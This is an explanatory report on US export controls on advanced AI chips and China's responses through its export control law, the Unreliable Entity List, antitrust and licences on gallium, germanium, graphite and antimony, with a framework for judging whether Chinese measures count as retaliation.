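# Chinese retaliation against US semiconductor controls: minerals, antitrust and purchase bans

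## The US chip controls and the Chinese laws used to answer them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. China has responded by limiting its exports of certain minerals, opening an antitrust case against the American chip designer Nvidia, and pressing Chinese firms not to buy American AI chips. In late 2025, the two governments agreed to a truce that suspended some measures on both sides, and they have since extended it to January 2027.

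The chips in dispute are mostly AI accelerators, which perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Those operations are most of the computation in training or running an AI model. Making accelerators depends on specialized firms that have few substitutes. Nvidia designs more of them than any other firm outside China. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and it depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. High-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and supplies it with data, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. American firms supply much of the remaining machinery and most of the design software. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that one country dominates and others cannot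 quickly replace. The US government can restrict supply at several of these chokepoints, directly or through allies. China's chokepoints are earlier in the chain, in the refining of certain metals.

### The American rules

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls on dual-use items, which are goods or technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS can control a product by putting it on the Commerce Control List, or a recipient by putting it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US items only under licence. It can also require a licence for goods made abroad if they were made with American technology or equipment (the "foreign direct product"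 rules) or contain enough American content (the "de minimis" rules). These rules, which lawyers call extraterritorial controls, can bring a chip made in Taiwan under US law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of the chip rules on 7 October 2022. The rule added certain chips, and computers containing them, to the Commerce Control List, required licences for items bound for supercomputers and chip production in China, and extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods (BIS, 2022). It also covered some chipmaking equipment and some of the help Americans could give Chinese chip plants. A chip was controlled only if it met both a threshold for computing speed and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the second threshold as 600 gigabytes a second. Licence applications to ship such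 chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

Companies complained that the rule took effect too quickly. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts.

### Total processing performance

The speed line needs a closer look, because every later argument about which chips China may buy turns on it. The 2023 rule calls the measure total processing performance, or TPP, and defines it as

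TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it makes chips that do many low-precision operations comparable with chips that do fewer high-precision ones. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

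Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the control threshold of 4,800. Its datasheet rates it at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates, so TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The 8-bit rate of 624 trillion operations a second gives the same result (624 × 8). The datasheet also lists rates twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the rule ignores those. The A100's fast link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the second threshold in the 2022 rule. BIS very likely set both thresholds with this chip in mind.

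Such narrow limits were easy to avoid. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe how Nvidia legally designed chips for China to avoid the data-exchange limit. BIS concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, and in October 2023 it dropped the data-exchange test.

### The October 2023 update

Since the update, a data-centre chip has needed a full licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic silicon. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 needs a full licence if that silicon covers about 270 square millimetres or less.

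CSET's plausible explanation for this second test is that officials probably worried Chinese firms would buy many weaker chips and link them together. Cutting the TPP threshold to 1,600 would have addressed this, but it would also have caught old data-centre chips and gaming cards that officials did not want to control. Density is a rough proxy for how modern a chip is. BIS also created a lighter band below the full-licence one, in which the seller notifies the agency and waits up to 25 days to learn whether it can sell without a licence. Gaming chips never need the full licence, and only the most powerful ones need the notification.

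The update also extended the controls to more countries. The 2022 chip controls had applied to China and Macau; the new ones covered 43 more countries, many of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, with the lightest treatment for buyers there who had no Chinese parent. A company headquartered in China now needed a licence to buy a fully controlled chip anywhere in the world. According to CSET, this was the first time BIS had used a buyer's headquarters in this way. Renting computing power from a foreign cloud company remained possible, and BIS addressed that gap only with its remote-access rule of November 2026. Two companion rules controlled more kinds of chipmaking equipment and put 13 Chinese entities (two chip developers and their subsidiaries) on the Entity List, according to a later addition to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on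 export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022).

### The package of 2 December 2024

The third step targeted China's ability to make chips more than the chips it buys. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, 3 types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory. Without this memory, an accelerator cannot receive data fast enough to be of much use, so a Chinese firm that could make its own processor would still need a supply of it. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including chip plants, toolmakers and investment companies.

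The less visible part of the package applied abroad. Two new foreign direct product rules brought certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment under US jurisdiction if the seller knew that it was going to China or that particular listed companies were involved. The usual allowance for American content did not apply to that equipment, so any amount of US-origin chips in a machine was enough. Chipmaking machines are full of electronics, which makes this condition easy to meet. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, counted eight major actions in the package and called the late-term controls "a bombshell".

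BIS kept adding to these controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, an Nvidia chip weakened to meet the limits for China, then reversed the decision in July, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). That September the Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

### Washington's reasons

The United States justifies the controls on military grounds. BIS argued in 2023 that advanced chips and supercomputers help develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on those chips can improve the design of all three. It also argued that China wants such models to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. BIS described its approach as "calibrated", with limited damage to ordinary trade.

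By December 2024 the stated aims were broader. BIS said it sought to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair China's development of an "indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The second aim covers much more than weapons, since a domestic chip industry also supplies phones and cars. Officials argued that, because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", advanced chips from a civilian plant may well end up in military systems, and the new tool controls applied only to advanced production. That is a reasonable defence of the rules as written, but the objective is still broad, and a Chinese official could quote that objective as evidence that the US is targeting the industry.

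### China's export control laws

China's main instrument is two years older than the October 2022 US chip rule, so it cannot have begun as a reply, whatever use Beijing later made of it. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) passed on 17 October 2020 and took effect that December. The Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020) traces the first draft submitted to the legislature to June 2017 and says the law fulfilled a longstanding wish to bring scattered ministry powers under one national framework.

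The National People's Congress' law gives the authorities wide powers over exports. They publish a list of controlled items, which exporters need a licence to ship, and can impose temporary controls on unlisted items. They can also ban exports of a controlled item outright, or only to a particular country, company or person. Licence applicants must document who will use the goods and for what, and the end user must promise not to pass them on without consent. Exporters can be fined five to ten times the value of the illegal business for shipping without a licence, and ten to twenty times for trading with a blacklisted buyer.

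Two articles of China's law are especially relevant to the dispute with Washington. Article 44 makes organisations and individuals outside China liable for violations that endanger China's national security and interests. Article 48 expressly allows China to take countermeasures against any country that endangers those interests "by abusing export control measures". American officials justify their own controls without any such clause. China's law does not define "abuse" or specify what form the countermeasures may take.

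The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the details four years later in its *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024), which took effect on 1 December 2024, one day before the American package. The regulation puts the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) in charge of dual-use exports and gives it 45 working days to decide a licence application. Time spent seeking expert opinions or inspecting an end user does not count towards the limit, and the limit does not apply to cases that need the State Council's approval. Temporary controls last up to two years, and MOFCOM can extend them twice, for a maximum of six years.

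MOFCOM can also put foreign buyers on a watchlist if they do not cooperate with checks, and on a "control list" if they break end-use rules or may endanger national security. The control list is the closest Chinese equivalent of the US Entity List, although the Unreliable Entity List described below has a more similar name. Chinese companies also need MOFCOM's consent before accepting a foreign government's export-control inspection, which gives Beijing a say in how Washington checks on exports it has licensed.

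Under Article 49, MOFCOM may require foreign companies to comply with the regulation when they transfer, between places outside China, goods that contain specified Chinese dual-use items or were made with specified Chinese technology. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024), a law firm's alert, calls this framework "not dissimilar" to the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. They are similar, but Article 49 is looser because it sets no percentage threshold for Chinese content and lets MOFCOM decide which items and destinations it covers.

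China's export control list is public. China Briefing's *China Issues New Export Control Regulations* puts it at about 700 items, a total that did not change when China merged its older lists in 2024. MOFCOM must also announce temporary controls. It must notify unsuccessful license applicants in writing, but the regulation does not require it to publish its refusals, its approvals or how long it took to decide, so outsiders who read the rule may not know how strictly officials apply it.

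Both texts give the same reasons for control: protecting national security and "interests", which can be read broadly, and meeting international obligations such as preventing the spread of weapons.

### The Unreliable Entity List, antitrust, cybersecurity review and customs

Export controls govern what leaves China. The remaining tools mostly work on foreign companies that want to sell or invest there.

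MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) allow the government to punish a foreign company that endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or that violates "normal market transaction principles" by cutting off normal dealings with a Chinese firm and causes that firm serious damage. A supplier that stops shipping to a Chinese customer because American law requires it could fit the second description. Penalties include fines, bans on trade with China and investment there, and entry bans for staff. An interagency body with its office in MOFCOM makes the decisions. The provisions do not name its other members, but Covington's *China Issues Regulations on Its Unreliable Entity List Framework* (2020) named the antitrust and cyberspace regulators as likely members.

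The Unreliable Entity List is the most public of the Chinese tools. The body that runs it must announce investigations, listings, penalties and removals, although it can list a company without an investigation where it considers the facts clear. When journalists asked whether the list was a countermeasure to American action against Huawei, WeChat and TikTok, MOFCOM (2020) denied it and called publication "a normal step in our legislative work". It said the purpose was to protect Chinese firms' lawful rights and a fair trading order. But the ministry also said it first announced the list in May 2019, the month BIS put Huawei on the US Entity List, which somewhat weakens the denial.

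The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law, which took effect in 2008 and was amended in 2022. SAMR can investigate abuse of a dominant market position and fine the offender between 1 and 10 per cent of the previous year's sales. It can also block a merger or attach conditions to it, even when both companies are foreign, if they do enough business in China. The law exists to protect competition and contains no reference to export controls. SAMR must publish a decision to block a merger or attach conditions, but it can keep much of an investigation out of public view and has wide discretion over when to open one.

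The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs cybersecurity reviews. Under measures revised in 2022, operators of critical infrastructure such as telecoms and power networks must submit a purchase of network equipment or services for review if it could affect national security. The measures also allow regulators to start a review themselves. A foreign product that fails a review can be shut out of those networks. CAC reports the outcome to the company under review but has no general duty to publish its reasoning.

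Customs officers enforce much of this at the port. Under the State Council's regulation, they may not release a listed item without an export licence. If they have evidence that undeclared goods might be controlled, they can question the exporter and ask MOFCOM to identify the goods. The shipment is held during this process, for which the regulation sets no time limit. Customs also inspects imports under separate legislation, so the same officers can delay foreign chips. Inspections leave little public record, and a campaign of strict checks can begin or end without a new rule.

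| Date | Measure | Authority | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2008, amended 2022 | Anti-Monopoly Law | SAMR | Fines for abuse of dominance; merger bans and conditions |
| 19 September 2020 | Unreliable Entity List | Interagency body with its office in MOFCOM | Trade, investment and entry bans on foreign companies |
| 1 December 2020 | Export Control Law | State Council and Central Military Commission bodies | Licences, export bans, countermeasures; customs checks |
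| 15 February 2022 | Revised cybersecurity review measures | CAC | Review of technology purchases for critical infrastructure |
| 7 October 2022 | First US chip rule | BIS | Licences for fast, well-connected chips and for chipmaking tools |
| 17 October 2023 | US update | BIS | Density test replaces data-exchange test; 43 more countries |
| 1 December 2024 | Dual-use regulation | MOFCOM, with customs | Licensing procedure, control list, reach over foreign-made goods |
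| 2 December 2024 | US package | BIS | 24 tool types, high-bandwidth memory, 140 Entity List additions |

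## What makes a measure retaliation

Retaliation means harming someone because of something they did earlier. The harm is usually easy to see, as when a ban on metal exports hurts the buyers. It is harder to tell whether China imposed the ban because of a US chip rule, since that depends on what its officials would have done without the rule, which nobody can observe directly.

Coercion and deterrence both aim to influence what the other side does in the future. A government coerces when it imposes or threatens a harmful measure to win a concession, and it should lift the measure once it gets what it wants. It deters when it tries to stop the other side from doing something it has not yet done. A government that bans exports after a new chip rule may simultaneously want to punish the other side for the rule, get the rule withdrawn and discourage the next one.

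Some moves are meant mainly for a domestic audience. In September 2010, after Japan released a Chinese fishing captain it had detained, China's foreign ministry demanded an apology and compensation. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, notes that the ministry demanded compensation once and then dropped the matter, and concludes that the demand was meant for a Chinese audience.

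A government may also restrict exports for reasons unrelated to any dispute. Restricting exports keeps more of a material at home and lowers its price there, which helps local manufacturers and may attract foreign ones. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2014 to build up its own processing industry. Global Trade Alert (2023), a service that monitors trade policy, estimates that the ban cut the supply of one main type of nickel ore on world markets by 42 per cent that year. The ban hurt foreign steelmakers, but it was not a response to anything they or their governments had done.

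### Weaponized interdependence

Older research on economic pressure mostly studied pairs of countries in which one depended on the other for oil or some other good. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks instead. Companies looking for efficiency tend to send their payments, data and parts through a few well-connected hubs. Newcomers join the hubs that others already use, and leaving is hard unless many others leave too. A state with legal authority over a hub can then use it against other states. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in such a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

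Farrell and Newman describe two ways of doing this. In the chokepoint effect, a state cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it. In the panopticon effect, the state collects the information that passes through the hub. They named the second effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. When the United States and its European allies agree, they can obtain information from SWIFT and exclude banks from it. In the case of the internet, American law lets Washington demand data from the large companies, but the country lacks the domestic institutions to make them cut other states off. So a state needs jurisdiction over the hub as well as laws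 and agencies that let it use that jurisdiction.

The American chip controls fit this model well, but China's mineral controls fit it less neatly because Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities that many suppliers sell without any shared infrastructure. Refined rare earths have few suppliers, which makes them a chokepoint, but refusing to sell them to a dependent customer is closer to the older form of pressure by one country on another. China's 2024 dual-use regulation moved its controls towards the network model by letting MOFCOM regulate trade between other countries. Licensing also produces something like a panopticon effect, since MOFCOM can learn from end-user papers which foreign factories depend on which metals.

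Farrell and Newman say that a government can use control of a hub to compel a change of policy or to deter unwanted actions. It could equally use that control to punish. The theory therefore helps identify who can inflict harm, but establishing why they did so takes other evidence.

### Five tests

The first test is how soon the Chinese measure followed the US control. A short gap suggests a connection, but less strongly when both sides act often. Suppose Washington announces four well-spaced controls a year, and an observer counts any Chinese measure within 14 days as a response. Those windows cover 56 days, so a Chinese measure issued on a random date has about a 15 per cent chance of falling in one. If the observer allows three months, the windows cover nearly the whole year and the test is useless.

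When officials cite a grievance as the reason for a measure, their statement is useful evidence of retaliation, although they may have planned the measure anyway. Denials are weaker evidence because China accepted limits on export restrictions when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which gives its officials a legal reason to avoid describing a restriction as punishment.

A measure is also more likely to be retaliation if its target matches the grievance. A measure that applies only to the country that imposed the original controls is hard to explain as environmental policy, because mining a tonne of ore does the same damage whoever buys it. Targeting the same industry, such as by restricting chip materials after chip controls, is weaker evidence because a government may have several reasons to control a valuable material.

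A measure is reversible if it ends when the grievance behind it is resolved. This test works best for identifying coercion, because punishment can continue after the offence has ended, and industrial policy should continue whether or not the grievance is resolved.

Finally, there may be evidence of earlier preparation, such as drafts, consultations or a series of similar measures. This often suggests that a measure is not retaliation, but governments also prepare retaliation in advance and wait for an occasion to use it. A draft with a publication date is much better evidence of what would have happened anyway than a draft without one.

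Suppose a ministry spends two years writing a licensing rule for a metal used in chips, because smugglers are evading the tax on it, and plans to publish the rule on 1 June. On 28 May, a rival country restricts chip sales. The ministry publishes on 1 June as planned, and a spokesman calls the rule a firm answer to the rival. The rule passes three tests for retaliation: it comes four days after the restrictions, retaliation is the stated reason, and it hurts the rival's chip industry. But the ministry would have published the same text on the same day even without the rival's restrictions.

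Now suppose the draft had exempted the rival's companies, and the ministry deleted the exemption on 30 May. The licensing rule would still be tax enforcement, but the deletion would be retaliation. If the rival backed down, the ministry might restore the exemption and keep the rule. It therefore makes sense to apply the tests separately to a measure's timing, scope, targets and enforcement, since officials may have decided each for a different reason.

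### The 2010 halt of rare earth exports to Japan

The best-known supposed case of Chinese mineral retaliation is also one of the most disputed. It concerns rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, engines and electronics. China produced more than 90 per cent of the world's supply in 2010. On 7 September that year, a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China calls the Diaoyu. According to Hagström (2012), in *‘Power Shift’ in East Asia?*, Japan arrested the captain, released his crew on 13 September and extended his detention by ten days on 19 September. China suspended talks and cancelled official visits. Japanese prosecutors freed the captain on 24 September.

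By then, traders were reporting that rare earth shipments from China to Japan had stopped on 21 September, two days after the extension. *Traders* (Yuasa 2010), an Associated Press report, quoted a trading company official who had heard that only shipments to Japan were affected and that the Chinese side had given no reason. *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, by Wang, Cook and Teixeira, cites a Japanese newspaper report in which an executive said Chinese customs officials had told his company to stop exports until the 29th. The captain's extended detention was due to end the same day, which may be a coincidence but suggests a link.

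The main rival explanation is industrial policy. Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, recounts that China had been reducing its rare earth export quotas since 2005 and that in July 2010 MOFCOM announced a 72 per cent cut for the rest of the year. She considers it plausible that officials wanted to shift profits from foreign buyers to Chinese manufacturers. One of Yuasa's traders was not worried by the halt because he expected the year's quota to run out at the end of September anyway. But Wang and colleagues found reports from the time in which industry observers expected the quotas to last until at least late October, and in which traders said that officials or others had dissuaded even producers with unused quota from exporting.

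Japan's economy ministry surveyed 152 firms that October, and 66 replied. All 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported some difficulty importing them, and 45 per cent said their goods had been stopped in the customs bond area. The survey is good evidence of disruption, though firms with problems had more reason to reply. It did not cover buyers in other countries, so it cannot show that Japan was the only target.

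#### The case against a targeted embargo

Johnston checked Japanese import records for signs of the embargo. He tracked six categories of rare earths at the four ports that handled most of them, which gave him 24 figures a month. A centrally enforced ban should have pushed nearly all of these figures down together, but 46 per cent of them rose from August to September, 17 per cent from September to October, and 41 per cent from October to November. Johnston concludes that if Chinese leaders ordered an embargo, it was "a very ragged one".

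The September figures are weak evidence because the reported halt began late in the month and ships needed several days to reach Japan, as Johnston acknowledges. October is a better test, and only four of its 24 figures (17 per cent) rose. The other 20 fell or stayed level. That rules out a complete ban but would fit a partial one, with some goods already at sea and others getting through despite the ban. The rises in November, when newspapers were still reporting a ban, are harder to reconcile with an embargo.

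Global Trade Alert tried a different method to get around the sharp price swings of the period. For each month, it calculated Japan's share of the rare earths that Western importers (the G7, the EU and Australia) bought from China, and divided it by Japan's median share from 2010 to 2019:

R = share in that month ÷ median share

An embargo aimed at Japan alone should push R far below 1. Over the decade, very large drops were rare for Japan and much more common for Australia, which bought very little. Global Trade Alert therefore calls the 2010 punishment of Japan "folklore". However, its own database lists the episode as an export ban that ran from 21 September to 20 November.

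This method would miss a lot. Wang and colleagues object that trade values lump cheap, plentiful rare earths together with the scarce ones that high-tech manufacturers need most, and that monthly totals can hide shorter stoppages. Traders reported that some shipments to the United States and Europe were also delayed that October. If so, Japan's share could have held steady while its supply shrank. But delays elsewhere would also weaken the claim that China was singling out Japan.

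#### Motive and outcome

The stated-reason test gives an unclear result. Chinese officials consistently denied any ban, and Premier Wen Jiabao said on 8 October that China would not obstruct the trade. But his commerce minister had suggested on television that Chinese companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism. According to Wang and colleagues, the Communist Party's *People's Daily* stated in late 2012 that China had in fact halted exports. The two countries were by then in dispute over the islands again, so the statement may have been a boast.

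The timing of the halt's end counts against simple coercion. Johnston thinks China escalated its rhetoric to force the captain's release, and if the halt had the same purpose, it should have ended when he was released on 24 September. Customs offices did clear some shipments a few days later, but Hagström dates the end of the halt to 19 November. China may have wanted to keep punishing Japan, the quotas may have become the reason shipments were held up, or local officials may have been slow to lift the restrictions. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

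Most likely, Chinese officials used an existing squeeze on exports to pressure Japan briefly, and the quota cuts prolonged the shortage. Wang and colleagues also describe the episode as opportunistic. The timing and traders' testimony make a link with the captain's detention probable, but the evidence that China's leaders ordered a full embargo is weaker. China also did not respond this way every time. Seaman (2012), in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, observed that no similar stoppage had appeared in the 2012 dispute.

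Whatever Beijing intended, Japan acted as if the threat was real. By early October it was negotiating over new mines in Mongolia. In Vekasi's statistical model, prices and quotas alone do not seem to explain how hard Japan worked to find other suppliers. This is evidence of what Japanese companies and officials believed, which is not quite the same as what China did. According to Global Trade Alert, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from 78 per cent in 2000–2010 to 46 per cent in 2020–2021.

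### China's claim that its controls do not discriminate

The Chinese government presents its export controls as ordinary security measures that follow international practice and do not discriminate between countries. This claim is strongest for rules that require a licence for exports to any country. The US government defends its own chip rules in the same way, so it can hardly object to security controls as such.

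Some Chinese measures single out a country. In December 2024 China restricted exports of several minerals to the United States, and on 6 January 2026 it announced controls on dual-use exports to Japan. The stated-reason test, which was difficult to apply in 2010, is easy to apply to the Japan controls. Geopolitechs' *China Plans to Reimpose Rare Earth Export Controls on Japan* links the January notice to remarks by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi about a possible Japanese military role in a conflict over Taiwan. CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* describes the restrictions as explicitly tied to Beijing's complaint that Japan had violated China's security and sovereignty interests.

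China could reply that these were still security measures, and that may be true, but a measure can be both a security control and retaliation. A government can sincerely regard another country's act as a threat and restrict exports in response. Security is then the legal ground for the measure, and the earlier act is its cause. The countermeasures clause in China's Export Control Law allows for this combination.

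Rules that apply to every destination are harder to judge, because officials can discriminate when they handle applications. RSIS's *Rare Earth and Southeast Asia* (2026) warns that China's licensing and compliance procedures can create sudden shocks and lasting uncertainty. An official reason may also fail under scrutiny. In 2014, for example, the WTO rejected China's environmental defence of its rare earth restrictions. The best evidence for equal treatment would be similar approval rates and waiting times for comparable buyers in different countries, but MOFCOM does not have to publish either.

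## Export licences and bans on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite

MOFCOM began restricting mineral exports nine months after the first US chip rule. It required licences for gallium and germanium from August 2023, for graphite from December 2023 and for antimony from September 2024. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China's customs agency reports exports by destination, so outsiders can see which countries stopped receiving the minerals.

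### What the materials do and where they come from

AI accelerators consist mainly of silicon, so a gallium shortage would not directly stop their production. Other chips use compounds of gallium with arsenic or nitrogen, which outperform silicon at tasks such as amplifying radio signals in phones, converting power in electric cars and producing laser light. Many military uses of these chips have no effective substitute, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a yearly mineral summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

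Makers of optical fibre add germanium to the glass core to raise its refractive index, which keeps the light inside the fibre. Germanium is also used in lenses for infrared cameras and as a base for the solar cells on satellites. Antimony slows the burning of plastics and hardens lead. Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*, attributes 40 per cent of US use to ammunition and lead alloys, with the alloys going largely into car batteries. Graphite forms the negative electrode, or anode, of lithium-ion batteries and is also used in steelmaking.

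Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 grams of it per tonne. Refineries can extract it from the liquid in which they dissolve the ore. A higher gallium price therefore hardly affects how much bauxite is mined, but it can lead refineries to install equipment to recover more of the metal. Germanium is also a by-product, recovered from the residues of zinc smelting and from coal ash. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) notes that most of the gallium and germanium in mined ore still goes to waste. Supply is limited by recovery capacity, which China has built. In 2025 it produced about 900 tonnes of primary gallium, 99 per cent of the world total, and had capacity for 1,600 tonnes.

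China's share of germanium is less certain, because most producers don't report their output. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) calls China the leading producer without giving a percentage. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* (2023) uses an older USGS figure of 67 per cent. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) puts China's share of refining at 92 per cent.

Of the four minerals, China has the least control over antimony. It mined about 40,000 of the world's 110,000 tonnes in 2025, not far ahead of Russia, though Wachtmeister puts China's share of refining at 63 per cent. *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart, 2026) puts China's share of natural graphite at 82 per cent, although its country figures for 2025 give about 80. China's share is larger further along the supply chain, where it makes 99 per cent of the spherical graphite used in anodes.

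### The gallium and germanium licences of July 2023

MOFCOM announced the first export licence requirements, for gallium and germanium, on 3 July 2023, to take effect on 1 August. They covered both metals and many of their compounds, including gallium arsenide, gallium nitride and germanium dioxide, as listed in the IEA's *2023 Export controls (gallium and germanium)* (2024). MOFCOM cited national security and interests and named no target country.

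Buyers used the month's notice to stock up. Chinese gallium exports rose to 7.58 tonnes in July, almost five times the June figure, then fell to zero in August, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. On 21 September a MOFCOM spokesman confirmed that some exporters had received licences, according to China Daily's *China approves certain export applications for gallium, germanium* (2023). The confirmation came 38 working days after the controls began, within the 45 that the 2024 regulation now allows for a decision.

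#### How an application works

When a German lens maker orders germanium from a Chinese refiner, the refiner, not the buyer, must apply for any export licence. The refiner first checks whether the product is on the control list. According to Mondaq's *China's export control for dual use items*, even an unlisted product needs a licence if the exporter knows that it may endanger national security or help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

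The refiner then puts together a file. Deloitte's *China export controls on gallium and germanium related items* lists the contents: the sales contract, a technical specification or test report, identity papers for the refiner's managers, details of the importer and the end user, and an end-use certificate. The refiner sends the file to its provincial commerce department, which forwards it to MOFCOM in Beijing.

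MOFCOM may consult other ministries before it decides, and it often misses its own deadline, according to the Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, a Canadian government guide. If it approves the application, the refiner receives either a single licence, which covers one shipment to one end user and lasts up to a year, or a general licence, which allows repeated shipments. Customs officers release the metal once they see the licence. If the lens maker later changes how it uses the germanium, the refiner must stop exporting and report the change, according to Mondaq's *Adapting to change*.

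#### Was it retaliation?

The timing is mixed evidence that the licences were retaliation. MOFCOM announced them nine months after the US rule of October 2022, which is a long delay for a reply. But the Netherlands and Japan, which also make advanced chipmaking machines, had said in March 2023 that they would join the controls, and the Dutch government published its detailed rules on 30 June, three days before MOFCOM's announcement. In *China places export controls on raw materials used in semiconductor manufacturing*, the law firm Winston & Strawn said the licences looked "calculated to respond" to the controls of the US and its allies. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes them as a warning shot that showed what China could do while limiting the wider damage.

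Customs data suggest that China's mineral controls targeted particular countries, although MOFCOM said in August 2024 that they were not aimed at any country. Wachtmeister found that recorded exports of gallium and germanium to the United States and the Netherlands stopped when the licence requirements took effect and did not resume. The United States had been one of the largest buyers of Chinese germanium, and the Netherlands had taken most of the raw gallium. Japan and Germany were receiving both metals again within months. Customs data can't show whether applications were refused or never filed, but exporters are unlikely to have lost interest in two of their main markets at the same time.

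Japan is an exception, since it had also joined the chip controls but still received gallium. Chinese officials may have cared mostly about the United States and cut off the Netherlands because traders there resell metal to American buyers. Germanium exports to Hong Kong, another trading hub, also ended, and Wachtmeister suspects that much of that metal had been re-exported to countries that China now restricts.

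Industrial policy probably played a part too. Average exports of raw gallium fell by 66 per cent, but exports of gallium already worked into shapes fell by only 4 per cent, which would suit a government that wanted to keep more of the processing at home. MOFCOM has also kept the licence requirement in force throughout the truce. China could well have introduced the requirement without any American chip rule, but its enforcement against American buyers looks much more like retaliation.

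### Graphite in October 2023, antimony in August 2024

On 20 October 2023, three days after BIS tightened its chip rules, MOFCOM announced export licence requirements for natural and artificial graphite, effective 1 December. The timing strongly suggests retaliation, but the other evidence for it is weak. MOFCOM titled the announcement an adjustment of existing temporary controls, and graphite matters far more to batteries than to chips. American buyers also kept receiving graphite, while exports of natural graphite to India, which had imposed no chip controls on China, stopped completely.

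Wachtmeister suggests that the graphite controls may have been partly a warning to the European Union, which was investigating Chinese subsidies for electric cars. That would explain the choice of a battery material. But Germany and Hungary continued to receive graphite, so any warning was mild. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that officials picked the date with Washington in mind.

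China next announced controls on antimony exports on 15 August 2024, with licences required from 15 September. Thomson Reuters' *China implements new export controls on antimony and superhard materials* lists the other items covered by the announcement: superhard materials, chiefly artificial diamond and cubic boron nitride, and the presses and methods for making them. MOFCOM also cited international obligations such as non-proliferation, a reason it had not given for gallium or graphite. Wachtmeister thinks this probably refers to antimony's military uses.

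The antimony licences came ten months after the last major US chip package. Exports to the United States stopped at once, which again suggests selective enforcement, but exports to India also stopped at once, and Europe received almost nothing. Only Japan, South Korea and Thailand have received more than a token amount of raw antimony since. Restrictions that broad are hard to read as a response to US chip policy, and concern about munitions explains them at least as well.

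### The notice of 3 December 2024

On 3 December 2024, one day after the large US package, MOFCOM issued its next measure, a short notice whose title named the United States as the target of stricter export controls. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) provides a full translation. The notice has two clauses, and most confusion about what is now in force comes from treating them as one.

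The first clause prohibits the export of any item on China's dual-use control list, not only minerals, to US military users or for military uses. The second clause covers particular materials, whoever the American buyer is. China would not "in principle" permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and it would check the end users and end uses of graphite more strictly. The words "in principle" left MOFCOM room to make exceptions.

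A further paragraph made any person or organisation in any country liable for passing Chinese-made items to American buyers in breach of either clause. According to Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US*, Chinese export rules had not previously contained such a broad ban on re-export. Bans on exports to named countries were also rare. A few weeks earlier, Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) had found lists of banned exports only for North Korea, and special licences for drug-making chemicals bound for Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan.

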